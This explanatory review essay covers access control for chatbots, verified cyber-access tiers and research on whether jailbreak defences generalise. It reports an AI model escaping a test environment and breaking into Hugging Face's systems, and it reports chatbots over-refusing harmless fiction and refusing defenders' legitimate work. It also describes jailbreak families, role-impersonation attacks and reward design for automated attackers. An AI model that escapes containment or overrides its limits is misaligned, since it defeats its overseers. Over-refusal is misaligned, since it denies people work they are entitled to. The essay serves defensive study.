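Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, using Llama-3-8B as the chatbot and a guide model with 184 million weights. They took the off-topic sample from a collection of general-knowledge questions. When they capped the probability of every answer in that sample at one in 100,000, VALID rejected 15% of good medical answers. On a standard medical test, the share of questions that the chatbot answered correctly and VALID let through fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a cap of one in ten billion, it fell to 47.7%. Allowing more attempts recovers some of the lost answers and raises the cap only in proportion to the number of attempts. Few companies would accept a 15% rejection rate for a public chatbot, but one might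 accept it for a service where a single off-topic answer would be very damaging.

VALID doesn't guarantee protection against abuse within the chatbot's subject. Because the guide assesses replies without the question, it may accept "once a year" as a reply to someone who asks a tax chatbot how often to shower. It also has little grasp of meaning. Emde and colleagues say that it may not be able to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and that their method probably can't make a chatbot behave well, only stop it from discussing other subjects. A medical guide could accept a cruel remark about a patient's weight if the remark used the vocabulary of medical papers. It could also accept a reply giving the dangerous dose of a sedative, because it is trained on text containing that kind of fact, and it would treat the reply the same way whether a pharmacist or an anonymous visitor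 had asked.

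## The case for deciding answers by who is asking

A pharmacist and a stranger can type the same question about a sedative, and no classifier could tell them apart from the words alone. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) uses this limit to argue for access control. The paper's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need the answer, and so may someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Researchers call knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses "dual-use".

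A chatbot that has only the text must treat everyone who sends the same question alike. Suppose 1,000 people send it and one of them means harm. The chatbot can answer everyone, including that person, or refuse everyone, including 999 honest people. Now suppose a verification step passes 90% of honest people and 5% of those who mean harm (both rates are invented). It turns away about 100 honest people instead of 999, and the share who mean harm falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 18,000 among those who pass. No threshold on the text could produce this result, because all 1,000 messages are identical.

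Users can explain why they are asking, and chatbots often take the explanation into account. Wybitul objects that safety training and guard models rely on context the user typed, which a dishonest user can make up. A professional certificate is harder to invent because somebody else has to issue it. Deleting the dangerous knowledge from the model wouldn't solve the problem either, since vaccine researchers would lose it too.

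### From a question to a decision

Wybitul proposes that chatbots refuse borderline requests by default and let people unlock particular subjects by proving who they are. Before launch, the operator's experts divide each field into content categories. Existing safety rules mostly list whole organisms or compounds, so the experts would have to break these into smaller pieces of knowledge and judge how often people use each piece for harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because its schedules list both controlled chemicals and their precursors.

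The operator then decides what proof each category requires. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Commercial services verify identities for less than $2 per person. An identity check shows little about what someone intends, but it creates a record for investigators and deters people who don't want to leave one.

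A question would then go through these steps:

1. The user asks about viral surface proteins, and the chatbot begins to write an answer.
2. A classifier reads the answer and places it in the high-risk category.
3. The system looks up whether the user's account has a biosafety certificate.
4. A certified virologist gets the answer. A student who has shown only an identity card gets a refusal that names the missing certificate.

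The response can also depend on how confident the classifier is. At 97% confidence, the system might refuse at once. At 60%, it might let the chatbot finish, log the exchange and run another check before showing the answer. It could also tighten the limits on a user who keeps asking for restricted material.

Wybitul considers three ways to classify the answer. The operator could train separate models, each without the knowledge its users aren't permitted to access, but it might then have to maintain dozens of them. The most practical choice is to adapt a guard model like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, though a small guard model can miss content that a larger chatbot can process. The third option, which Wybitul describes as entirely theoretical, is to confine each restricted subject to a small module inside the network and check the user's permission whenever that module switches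 on. An attacker who avoided the check by keeping the module off would also lose access to the knowledge in it.

### How many people would have to verify

Wybitul argues that access control is a strict improvement where a chatbot already refuses a request, because honest users can either accept the refusal, as they do now, or verify themselves and get the answer. The argument is right about usefulness but slightly overstates safety. The chatbot used to refuse everyone, so each dishonest person who passes the check is a new risk, and the operator has to make the check strict enough that the added usefulness outweighs that risk.

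The choice is harder for questions that chatbots currently answer. Restricting these would make split requests more difficult, but honest users would have to verify themselves to get answers they now get freely. Wybitul estimates that a deliberately crude gate, covering every question about the biology of pathogens, would affect 0.85% of queries. The estimate comes from a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose descriptions contained fragments such as "virus", "genom" and "infect".

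This is a rough figure. The list of fragments also includes "neuro" and "protei", so it takes in biology unrelated to pathogens, and it misses questions about viruses in conversations mainly about something else. Such a gate would probably still affect a small share of traffic, but it would stop 17 times as many exchanges as Anthropic's final classifier system, which refused 0.05%. Most of the burden would fall on a few groups, such as biology students, laboratory staff and patients with infections. Each person might have to verify only once, though, whereas a classifier can wrongly refuse the same person every day.

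### Verified access in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity companies need help with many tasks that would also help an intruder, and AI developers have built their most detailed access rules for these companies. OpenAI began piloting such rules on 5 February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from a developer hoping to fix them or an attacker hoping to exploit them. OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions had caused friction for people working in good faith.

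OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place by May. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malicious software and checking that repairs had worked. The safeguards still blocked their requests to steal passwords, deploy malicious software or attack other people's systems. A smaller group could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI said it had trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable.

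In August, OpenAI added Blue and Red tiers to Daybreak, its security programme, and offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The next version followed on 5 November. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained it to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that a researcher sets. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful if misused.

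Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic, 2026). Previously, professionals could apply for a single level of access with fewer blocks, and a separate programme, Project Glasswing, gave the model Claude Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the current rules.

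| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
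| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, it must also confirm that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. A testing firm can prove its expertise with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

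Approved users still face limits. At all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage, and it warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work. It generally requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will require a login method that resists phishing and will no longer accept API keys, the codes that let software connect to the model.

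A verified company could undermine the arrangement by reselling its access to unverified customers. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for each outside service and does not yet accept any product whose customers can write their own prompts for the model.

### Age checks

Age checks apply the same idea to a single fact about the user. With them, a chatbot could avoid telling a small child that Santa Claus is dead but still tell an adult. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would estimate whether users were under 18 from how they used it, and would apply its stricter rules for minors when it was unsure. Character.AI, a companion service where users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s that November.

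California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take measures against sexually explicit material. The law does not itself require an age check.

Estimating a user's age is less reliable than checking a document, but less intrusive. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its estimator flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It flags 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so two-thirds of its flags are right. This is far better than the 8% in the earlier example because minors are more common here than abuse was there. But 45,000 adults must then show a document or accept rules meant for teenagers, and 10,000 minors go unnoticed. Asking everyone for a document would prevent most of these errors, but the service would have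 to collect a million people's identities.

### A secret key in the weights

Anthropic's programme adjusts the safeguards around the model according to the user's tier. Several research groups have instead tried to build permissions into the model itself.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, trained models to discuss a restricted subject only when a secret key appeared in the system prompt. The key was a meaningless string of ten random tokens. For each restricted question, the researchers prepared a full answer and a refusal. The model learned to prefer the answer when the key was present and the refusal when it was absent, by minimising this loss:

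loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(preferred) ÷ p₀(preferred)) − log(p(other) ÷ p₀(other)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model now gives a response, p₀ is the probability before this training, β sets how strongly the difference counts, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22 if training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other.

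Liu and colleagues tested the method on medical questions and on facts about invented authors, which the models could not have learned elsewhere. The three models correctly gave or withheld answers in 99.7% to 100% of cases with the medical questions and 94.8% to 98.1% with the invented authors. The models' general ability hardly changed.

No wrong key worked in the researchers' tests, and guessing the right one is impractical because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 ten-token keys. But these tests left out jailbreaks that try to get the restricted answer without a key, which an attacker would surely also try. The design also has only one fixed key and two levels of access. If the key leaks, anyone who has it can unlock everything, and the operator can't revoke one person's access without changing the key for everyone. An ordinary database of user accounts handles this much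 better because the operator can remove one person's access by deleting one line.

### Writing out the permission check

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, replace the shared key with labels that state each user's permissions. The operator puts the labels in the system prompt, where the user can't edit them directly. Before answering, the model has to write three things: which permission the request needs, which permissions the user has, and whether they match. The rule it learns is

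answer if C_required ⊆ C_user, and otherwise refuse.

C_required is the set of labels needed for the question and for any documents or tools involved, and C_user is the user's set. Someone with only the label "chemistry" can't ask a biology question unless they also have the label "biology". Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples where the user had the right labels, the wrong labels or none. Users with the wrong labels are a useful test because a model might answer anyone who has any label at all.

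The researchers tested three small models on questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, using eight kinds of attack. When the user had the wrong label, the attack success rate never exceeded 0.27%. The rate was equally low for users with no label on the two larger models, which have 7 and 8 billion weights. On the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion, the rate for these users reached 9.1%, and 6.5% of unauthorised requests succeeded without any attack.

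Authorised users lost some accuracy. On a general exam covering 57 subjects, each with its own label, the models scored 3 to 10 points lower than models with ordinary fine-tuning. The loss was much smaller on the hazard questions, which had only three labels, and one model improved.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the written check controls the answer. When they inserted a false statement into the check for a user who had permission, such as that the labels didn't match, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. This is strong evidence that the model acts on what it has written. But all the insertions pushed the model towards refusing. An attacker would want to insert a false statement that the labels match, and the model's dependence on the check might then be a weakness.

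### Steering the activations

Permissions also leave traces in a model's activations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces different clusters of activations depending on which permission accompanies it. Their method, AAAC, needs no fine-tuning. It records the average activations for each permission, called an anchor, and measures how far a new request lies from the user's own anchor. The system leaves nearby requests alone and refuses distant ones. For those in between, it changes the activations h by adding

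v = α(c_user − h) − β × (the sum of (c_j − h) over all forbidden permissions j),

where c_user is the user's anchor, c_j is the anchor of a forbidden permission, and α and β set the strength of the pull and the push. Suppose there is only one activation, with a value of 2. The user's anchor is at 0 and a single forbidden anchor is at 4. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, then v = 0.5 × (−2) − 0.1 × 2 = −1.2, and the activation moves to 0.8. It is now closer to the permitted anchor and further from the forbidden one.

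The researchers tested this on 11,000 questions with different answers for five company departments, such as finance and legal. They report that AAAC reduced permission violations by up to 86.5%, but violations were already rare without it. The largest relative reduction was on Google's Gemma, where the rate fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. The measure counts restricted terms in the output, so it could miss a secret expressed in other words.

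When users falsely claimed another role, about 90% of attacks succeeded against models with no permission rules, and 28% to 31% succeeded when the system prompt stated the rules. With AAAC, 8% to 10% succeeded. That is a large improvement, but a defence that fails against about one attack in ten is still weak protection for anything dangerous. AAAC also made answers 10% to 25% slower.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, make the intervention more precise. They found that most of the change caused by permissions lies in a few directions. In one model with 3,584 activations per layer, 13 directions accounted for 80% of it. Permit alters the activations only within a small set of learned directions:

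h_new = h + α × Rᵀ(z_new − z), where z = Rh.

The matrix R extracts the part of h that lies in those directions, z_new is that part adjusted for the user's permission, and α is the strength of the change. The "offset" variant can shift and mix the values, while the "gated" variant can only shrink them. Because Permit changes nothing outside these directions, it should do less damage to the rest of the answer.

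Sun and colleagues tested it on hospital records, with four roles and four levels of access for each. Leakage in the table is the share of answers that disclosed something above the user's level. F1 measures how accurately the answers gave the information the user was allowed to have.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: leakage | F1 | Qwen2.5-7B: leakage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 85.3% | 97.0% | 77.3% |
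| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 83.2% | 42.2% | 53.8% |
| Permit, gated | 0.1% | 81.9% | 11.0% | 71.1% |
| Permit, offset | 0.0% | 82.8% | 2.5% | 80.4% |

The offset variant clearly beats written rules on both models, and on Qwen it also gives much better answers. When users tried to talk Llama into ignoring its limits, leakage was 1.0% with this variant and 14.0% with written rules. Sun and colleagues say that Permit offers no formal guarantee and that operators should use it to strengthen their existing access control, not replace it. That seems right, because the model in these tests had already been given the restricted records. A hospital could avoid most of the leakage by not passing those records to a clerk's chatbot.

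### Checking permissions outside the model

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, compared internal and external checks on a task with unambiguous right answers. A language model translates a user's question into a database query, and the user's role determines which tables and columns they may see. If a clerk may see the table of students but not the column of email addresses, the system should refuse the clerk's question about students' emails.

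The researchers defined four roles for each of 233 databases from the Spider and BIRD collections and tried three designs. In the first, one model read the rules and decided whether to answer. In the second, one model wrote the query without considering permissions, and a second model, the verifier, checked it against the rules. In the third, they fine-tuned a model to respect permissions by itself. The table shows F1 scores for refusals in the first two designs when the prompts contained no worked examples.

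| Model | Spider: one model | With verifier | BIRD: one model | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.7% | 87.7% | 70.1% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 83.2% | 88.3% | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 71.3% | 87.1% | 63.3% | 83.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.9% | 87.4% | 55.2% | 81.6% |

The verifier helped every model here, especially the weaker ones. Its job is easier because it can see which tables and columns the finished query uses. But when the prompts included worked examples, the verifier lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 83.2% to 77.5% on Spider and from 78.0% to 72.0% on BIRD, although Klisura and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent.

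Fine-tuned Mistral had the best score on Spider, 93.3%, but it had trained on other Spider examples and scored only 66.3% on BIRD. Every design did worse with longer policies. On BIRD, the verifier's score fell from about 90% with short policies to 69% with long ones. A company with hundreds of roles and exceptions should therefore expect worse results than those in the table.

Even the better scores would be poor for a security system. With GPT-4o-mini as both writer and verifier, the system wrongly allowed about 14% of the forbidden requests on Spider. The researchers produced the correct labels with an ordinary program that compared each query with the permissions, so they already had a perfect checker. For restrictions on stored data, an operator should let such a program decide what the chatbot can retrieve, with the methods inside the model as a second defence.

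No such program exists for what a model learned in training. The knowledge that answers a question about viral proteins isn't stored in a labelled column, so the system has to recognise the subject before it can check the user's permission.

### The gate needs a good classifier

If the classifier doesn't recognise that an answer is restricted, the user's identity never comes into it. Suppose it recognises a share r of restricted answers, and a share b of dishonest people manage to pass verification. The share of harmful requests that get an answer is then

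(1 − r) + r × b.

If r is 90% and b is 5%, this is 14.5%. Perfect verification would reduce it only to 10%, while raising r to 99% would reduce it to about 6%. In this example, the operator gains more from improving the classifier than from improving verification. Access control therefore can't replace guard models, and it inherits their vulnerability to jailbreaks.

Narrow categories make it harder for a classifier to identify which permission a question requires. Li and colleagues also tested an external classifier for this task. With three broad labels, authorised users' accuracy was at most 2.5 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, but with 57 exam subjects it was 13 to 14 points lower. Wybitul's proposal to divide each field into many small pieces of knowledge would make the rules fairer, but it could also lead to more classification errors.

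Supporters can reply that access control makes the classifier's false alarms less harmful, because a wrongly blocked user can verify and continue, which an ordinary filter doesn't allow. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes this from the user's side. During a coding session on 26 September, a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5.5 and handed the work to a weaker model. The classifiers read files and search results as well as the user's messages, so the trigger may not have been anything van de Meer typed. Van de Meer applied to the programme the same day and got access.

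### Stolen accounts, privacy and missing certificates

A certificate proves that somebody met a standard, but the person typing may be someone else. AAAC assumes that no one steals credentials or impersonates another user, which keeps the experiment simple but leaves out an obvious attack. If a programme has 10,000 verified accounts and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of being stolen or lent, the operator should expect about ten such cases a year. Phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and limits on the number of users all lower the risk for each account. They don't stop an authorised employee from misusing access, so operators still need to monitor verified users and keep some requests forbidden for everyone.

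Monitoring verified users creates a privacy problem, because the operator can link sensitive questions to real names. Specialists in Anthropic's programme accept closer surveillance in return for a Claude with fewer blocks. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this trade but overstates it by saying the filters are gone, since some blocks remain. Wybitul suggests clear privacy policies and tools that analyse usage without exposing individual conversations. Anthropic is also preparing a system that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

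Security professionals can weigh these terms and decline them, but a patient who wants to ask about an HIV infection may not ask at all if doing so requires a passport. That loss won't appear in any count of refusals. This is a good reason to restrict only specialised details and leave general medical information open.

Certificates also favour people who work for established institutions. A competent researcher may live in a country that doesn't issue the required certificate. Wybitul proposes that operators work with regional authorities and review such cases by hand until a better route exists. Anthropic similarly lets small testing firms submit staff certifications and redacted reports if they lack a major accreditation. Independent researchers can get Defense Access, but individuals cannot apply for the higher tiers, however skilled they are.

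### Delays for defenders

Security staff often need an answer immediately. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when a chatbot refuses legitimate work. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products. His main example is an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face staff asked their usual cloud model to help investigate, but it refused, and they lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions.

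Bianco argues that most organisations could not have switched so easily, and that attackers face no such delay because they can run unrestricted models themselves. He wants defenders to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready.

Verified access addresses part of this complaint, because it is meant to spare approved defenders these refusals. It works only if they apply before they need it, since even a two-day wait for approval is much too long during a break-in, and the wait for Red Team Access is currently more than two weeks. Classifiers still block some permitted work, so even an approved team would be wise to follow Bianco's advice about a fallback.

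The point about attackers is harder to answer. Access controls on Claude or ChatGPT protect the public only to the extent that these models can do harmful things that freely available ones can't. Bianco thinks open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, restricting an ability may help only until an open model acquires it, but the restriction burdens honest users for as long as it remains. That is a reason to review the restricted categories regularly and remove those that no longer protect anyone.

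### Insults and hate

Knowing who a user is does little to stop a chatbot from producing insults, threats or hate. The right answer to a question about viral proteins can depend on who is asking, but a racist insult is unwanted whoever asks for it, whatever their profession. An operator who knew every user's name and occupation would still need a chatbot that avoids abusive language or a classifier that catches it.

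Who is asking can matter in a few cases. A content moderator may need examples of hate speech to test a filter, and a historian may need a faithful account of propaganda. An operator could give them wider access, although they usually need quotation or analysis, which a good chatbot should be able to provide to any adult. An operator may also have good reason to use age checks to set stricter limits on swearing or cruel jokes for children.

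People may also be less willing to provoke a chatbot if they have to use their real names. Some of those who taught Tay to deny the Holocaust might have stayed away if they had needed to show a passport. But a chatbot can insult someone who only asked about a train, and checking that person's identity would not prevent the insult.

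## Do the defences hold against attacks they were not built for?

Jailbreaks fall into families. Some hide a request in a story, for example, while others translate it or reword it after every refusal. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot against five families and then tests it on five others. Supporters of adversarial training expect the chatbot to resist all ten better than before, because they think it learns to recognise a harmful request in any form. Critics expect an improvement only on the five it trained on, because they think training fixes only known weaknesses and an attacker can succeed by finding a single new one.

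Researchers also disagree about whether guard models hold up against unfamiliar attacks. Llama Guard, one such model, blocked far fewer harmful requests when Yang and colleagues disguised them in ways it had not been trained on.

### The 2023 argument

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that jailbreaks have two causes, mismatched generalisation and competing objectives.

Mismatched generalisation means that safety training does not cover everything the model can do. A language model learns from an enormous range of text, so it can read rare languages and odd formats that were not included in its safety training. It can therefore understand a harmful request in one of these forms without having learned to refuse it.

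Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to avoid harm. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a request that makes them conflict, so that the chatbot can refuse only by disobeying an instruction that looks harmless.

Attacks based on these two ideas worked on almost every request that Wei and colleagues tried on the leading chatbots of the time. They argued that making models bigger wouldn't help. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, which is the same at any size, and a larger model may gain more abilities that safety training doesn't cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

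Later evidence also suggests that size alone does not make a model more resistant. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. On average, 61.9% of attacks succeeded against Mistral-7B and 61.8% against Qwen3-235B, which has more than 30 times as many weights. But only 16.8% succeeded against OpenAI's o1-mini, so some developers had made their models much more resistant by means other than size.

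Of the two causes, gaps in coverage have been easier to fix. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude models and found that fixed disguises had almost stopped working but adaptive attacks had not. The newest model resisted less than its predecessor, though the attacking model had also changed. Developers can evidently close a gap in coverage once they know about it. The conflict between helpfulness and refusal has been harder to remove, and it also led R2D2 to refuse harmless questions.

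### Matching disguised requests to plain ones

If a chatbot refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version, a developer can train it to treat the two alike. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, do this inside the network. They run the plain request through a frozen copy of the original model and the disguised one through the model in training. They then minimise

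loss = the sum over layers ℓ and tokens t of ‖h_new(disguised)[ℓ, t] − h_old(plain)[ℓ, t]‖²,

where h is the list of activations at a given layer and token. The sum covers only about six tokens, the markers that end the user's message and open the chatbot's turn, because these are the same in both versions. If the activations there are (3, 1) for the plain request and (1, 2) for the disguised one, the loss is 2² + 1² = 5. At a loss of 0, the chatbot would start its answer from the same internal state in both cases, so it should refuse both. The method therefore can't make a chatbot safer than it already is on plain requests.

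Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on about 100 pairs each. They trained a separate attacker against each defended model by reinforcement learning, which tries several options, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The attackers succeeded almost every time against the undefended models and almost never against three of the five defended ones. Training the models on outputs instead of activations protected them less reliably.

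This is good evidence for the supporters' view, because the attacker could look for weaknesses that the 100 pairs had not fixed. It is less clear how much usefulness the model lost. Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam fell by a few points, but such an exam barely measures over-refusal.

### An attacker that finds its own attacks

*CHASE* tests the supporters' claim across several families of attack. Its researchers, at the University of New South Wales, trained one language model to attack another. They gave the attacker no examples of jailbreaks and only asked it to reword harmful requests without changing their meaning. It learned by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

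reward = bypass score × intent score

The bypass score is 0 if the chatbot refuses and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the answer is. The intent score measures how well the answer fulfils the original request. A rewording that gets a detailed answer to a harmless question instead might score 1 for bypass and 0 for intent. Multiplying the two scores gives this failed attack 0, whereas adding them would reward it.

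The researchers trained the defender, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 800 harmful requests that it already refused and about 800 of the attacker's rewordings that it had answered. The first stage also used reinforcement learning. The defender scored 0 for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, with higher scores for refusals that gave reasons or pointed to something safe. This raised its refusals of the rewordings from 0% to only 48%. Reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same prompt, and if the defender complies every time, all its answers score 0 and the comparison can't show which is better.

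In the second stage, the researchers had the half-trained chatbot write many varied answers to each rewording, then trained it directly on the best refusal. They mixed in helpful answers to ordinary requests to limit how often it refused harmless requests.

The researchers then tested the defender on five kinds of attack that had played no part in the training, using 100 harmful requests from each of two collections. They scored each answer from 0 to 1:

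score = (1 − r) × (c + s − 2) ÷ 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s are ratings, from 1 to 5, of how convincing and how specific the answer is. The table shows the results averaged over the two collections.

| Kind of attack | Original score | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording after each refusal | 0.667 | 0.508 | −24% |
| Branching search over rewordings | 0.538 | 0.270 | −50% |
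| Evolutionary search | 0.564 | 0.216 | −62% |
| Persuasion | 0.559 | 0.270 | −52% |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.097 | +48% |

The overall average fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. As the attacker and defender continued to train in turn, the reduction reached 76.0% by the third round.

The training did carry over to kinds of attack it had not included, as the supporters predicted, but the protection is partial. Averaged over the ten tests, refusals rose from 33% to about 52%, so almost half of the attacks still got some kind of answer. When the attacker reworded its request after each refusal, the refusal rate on one collection of requests stayed at 11% after training, although the chatbot's answers became less convincing. Translation attacks, which had rarely worked before training, became slightly more effective.

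The researchers also repeated the whole procedure with stored attacks from a single known family instead of the attacker's rewordings. This version's average score fell by 28.6%. The critics' view fits this version better, because it resisted that family well but the others much less.

The researchers conclude that the result came from letting the attacker discover its own attacks. A greater variety of attacks could explain it equally well, because the comparison used only one fixed family of attacks. Chen and colleagues' experiments with latent training and MOOD's tests of varied data both suggest that variety helps, at least in some cases. Testing a version trained on a broad mixture of known attacks would distinguish between the two explanations.

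### Is the cost the source of the strength?

The trained chatbot refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests. On XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it answered only 44.4%. The refusals followed a pattern:

| Harmless prompts about | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with two meanings | 44% |
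| Figures of speech | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Games and fiction | 8% |

The chatbot also got worse at open-ended questions. Its score on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers out of ten, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in categories that need reasoning.

*CHASE* argues that a chatbot refuses harmless stories for the same reason that it resists unfamiliar attacks, so a developer can't get the resistance without the refusals. The attacker in the study discovered fiction and role-play by itself, and the defender learned to refuse them. The paper cites a 2023 finding by Yi Liu and colleagues that 98% of the jailbreaks people were using involved some form of pretending.

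The training plausibly carried over because the chatbot learned to react to fictional framing. If so, it should resist any attack that uses such framing, including kinds it was not trained on. This also fits the poor result on translation, which does not require a fictional framing.

But a habit of refusing fiction is much cruder than the general resistance that supporters hope for. Very few requests to pretend are jailbreaks, even if most jailbreaks involve pretending. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 jailbreaks, 98 of which involve pretending, and 20,000 harmless requests for stories and games (the counts are invented). If it refused all pretending, it would refuse about 204 harmless requests for every attack it stopped.

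The argument also doesn't explain all of the defence's drawbacks. The chatbot refused most harmless prompts that used figures of speech or words with two meanings, although few jailbreaks depend on either. Its reasoning also became weaker, which doesn't protect anyone. A set of handwritten role-play jailbreaks, where the defence should have helped most, still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

A company that runs a banking assistant might accept this trade-off, since its customers rarely ask for stories, but it would ruin a chatbot for novelists or game players.

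### How similar the new attack is

Other studies suggest that protection depends on how closely a new attack resembles the old ones. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) trained a model against four families of attack that plant misleading text in its input. The attacks' success rate fell from 20.0% to 0.4% on the two families that used planted sentences. It also fell from 33.4% to 3.4% on three new families of planted sentences, but only from 25.4% to 20.2% on two families that used unusual characters or floods of text. In one case, training on a single family raised the success rate of an unfamiliar one by 6.2 percentage points. These attacks aimed to mislead the model, not to make it produce abuse, but the results show that one round of training can weaken some attacks while leaving others almost as effective or making them more so.

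*Snare* (2026) had a better result. It targets suffix attacks, the kind that R2D2 trained on, but it also reduced the average success rate of handwritten jailbreaks from 38% to 4%, of attacks based on linguistic structure from 41% to 8%, and of attacks written by another language model from 17% to 6%.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) complicates the supporters' case in a different way. The method learns which parts of a network's attention mechanism to strengthen or weaken. A version trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% for a version also trained on two families of jailbreak. Both accepted about 98% of ordinary harmless requests and refused about 10% of borderline ones.

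This supports the idea of general resistance but suggests that a model may not need to train on attacks to acquire it. Chen and colleagues, however, found that the version of their model trained to refuse without an attacker was the most vulnerable. The results may differ because the two methods change different parts of the network, but nobody has tested both against the same attacks.

### Guard models and held-out attacks

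Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tested whether a guard model's training holds against attacks it did not include. The study covers one broad class of attack that leads a guard model to let a harmful request through. Kanwat divided the class into families and kept some of them out of training, along with some of the material the attacks used. The training taught the guard model to give a message a harm score at least as high as that of its most harmful part.

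Attack success fell from 69.4% to between 0.7% and 1.4% on the attack families used in training, and from 75.0% to between 0.8% and 1.6% on the held-out families. The guard model had therefore learned something about the whole class of attacks, not just how to block the families it was trained on.

Two untrained defences checked for patterns from a fixed list. They stopped every attack from the families that Kanwat used for training, but missed about 23% of attacks from the held-out families. Nearly all of the missed attacks came from two families that the list didn't cover. Extending the list would have caught them, but it would have needed extending again for a new family. One of the two defences also flagged 58.6% of harmless texts laid out like the attacks, compared with 5.0% for the trained guard model.

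Ordinary adversarial training, which labels each example harmful or harmless, stopped the held-out attack families about as well as training with Kanwat's rule. But in a test that moved the harmful text to a different place, the ordinarily trained guard model flagged only about 8% of messages, while the one trained with Kanwat's rule flagged at least 95%.

These results cover only requests that the guard model would normally catch, and without any attack it caught just 47% of harmful items. If the same rates held for all harmful messages, the held-out attacks would have reduced its recall to about 12%, and training would have restored it to about 46%. Even after training, the model would still miss more than half of undisguised harmful messages.

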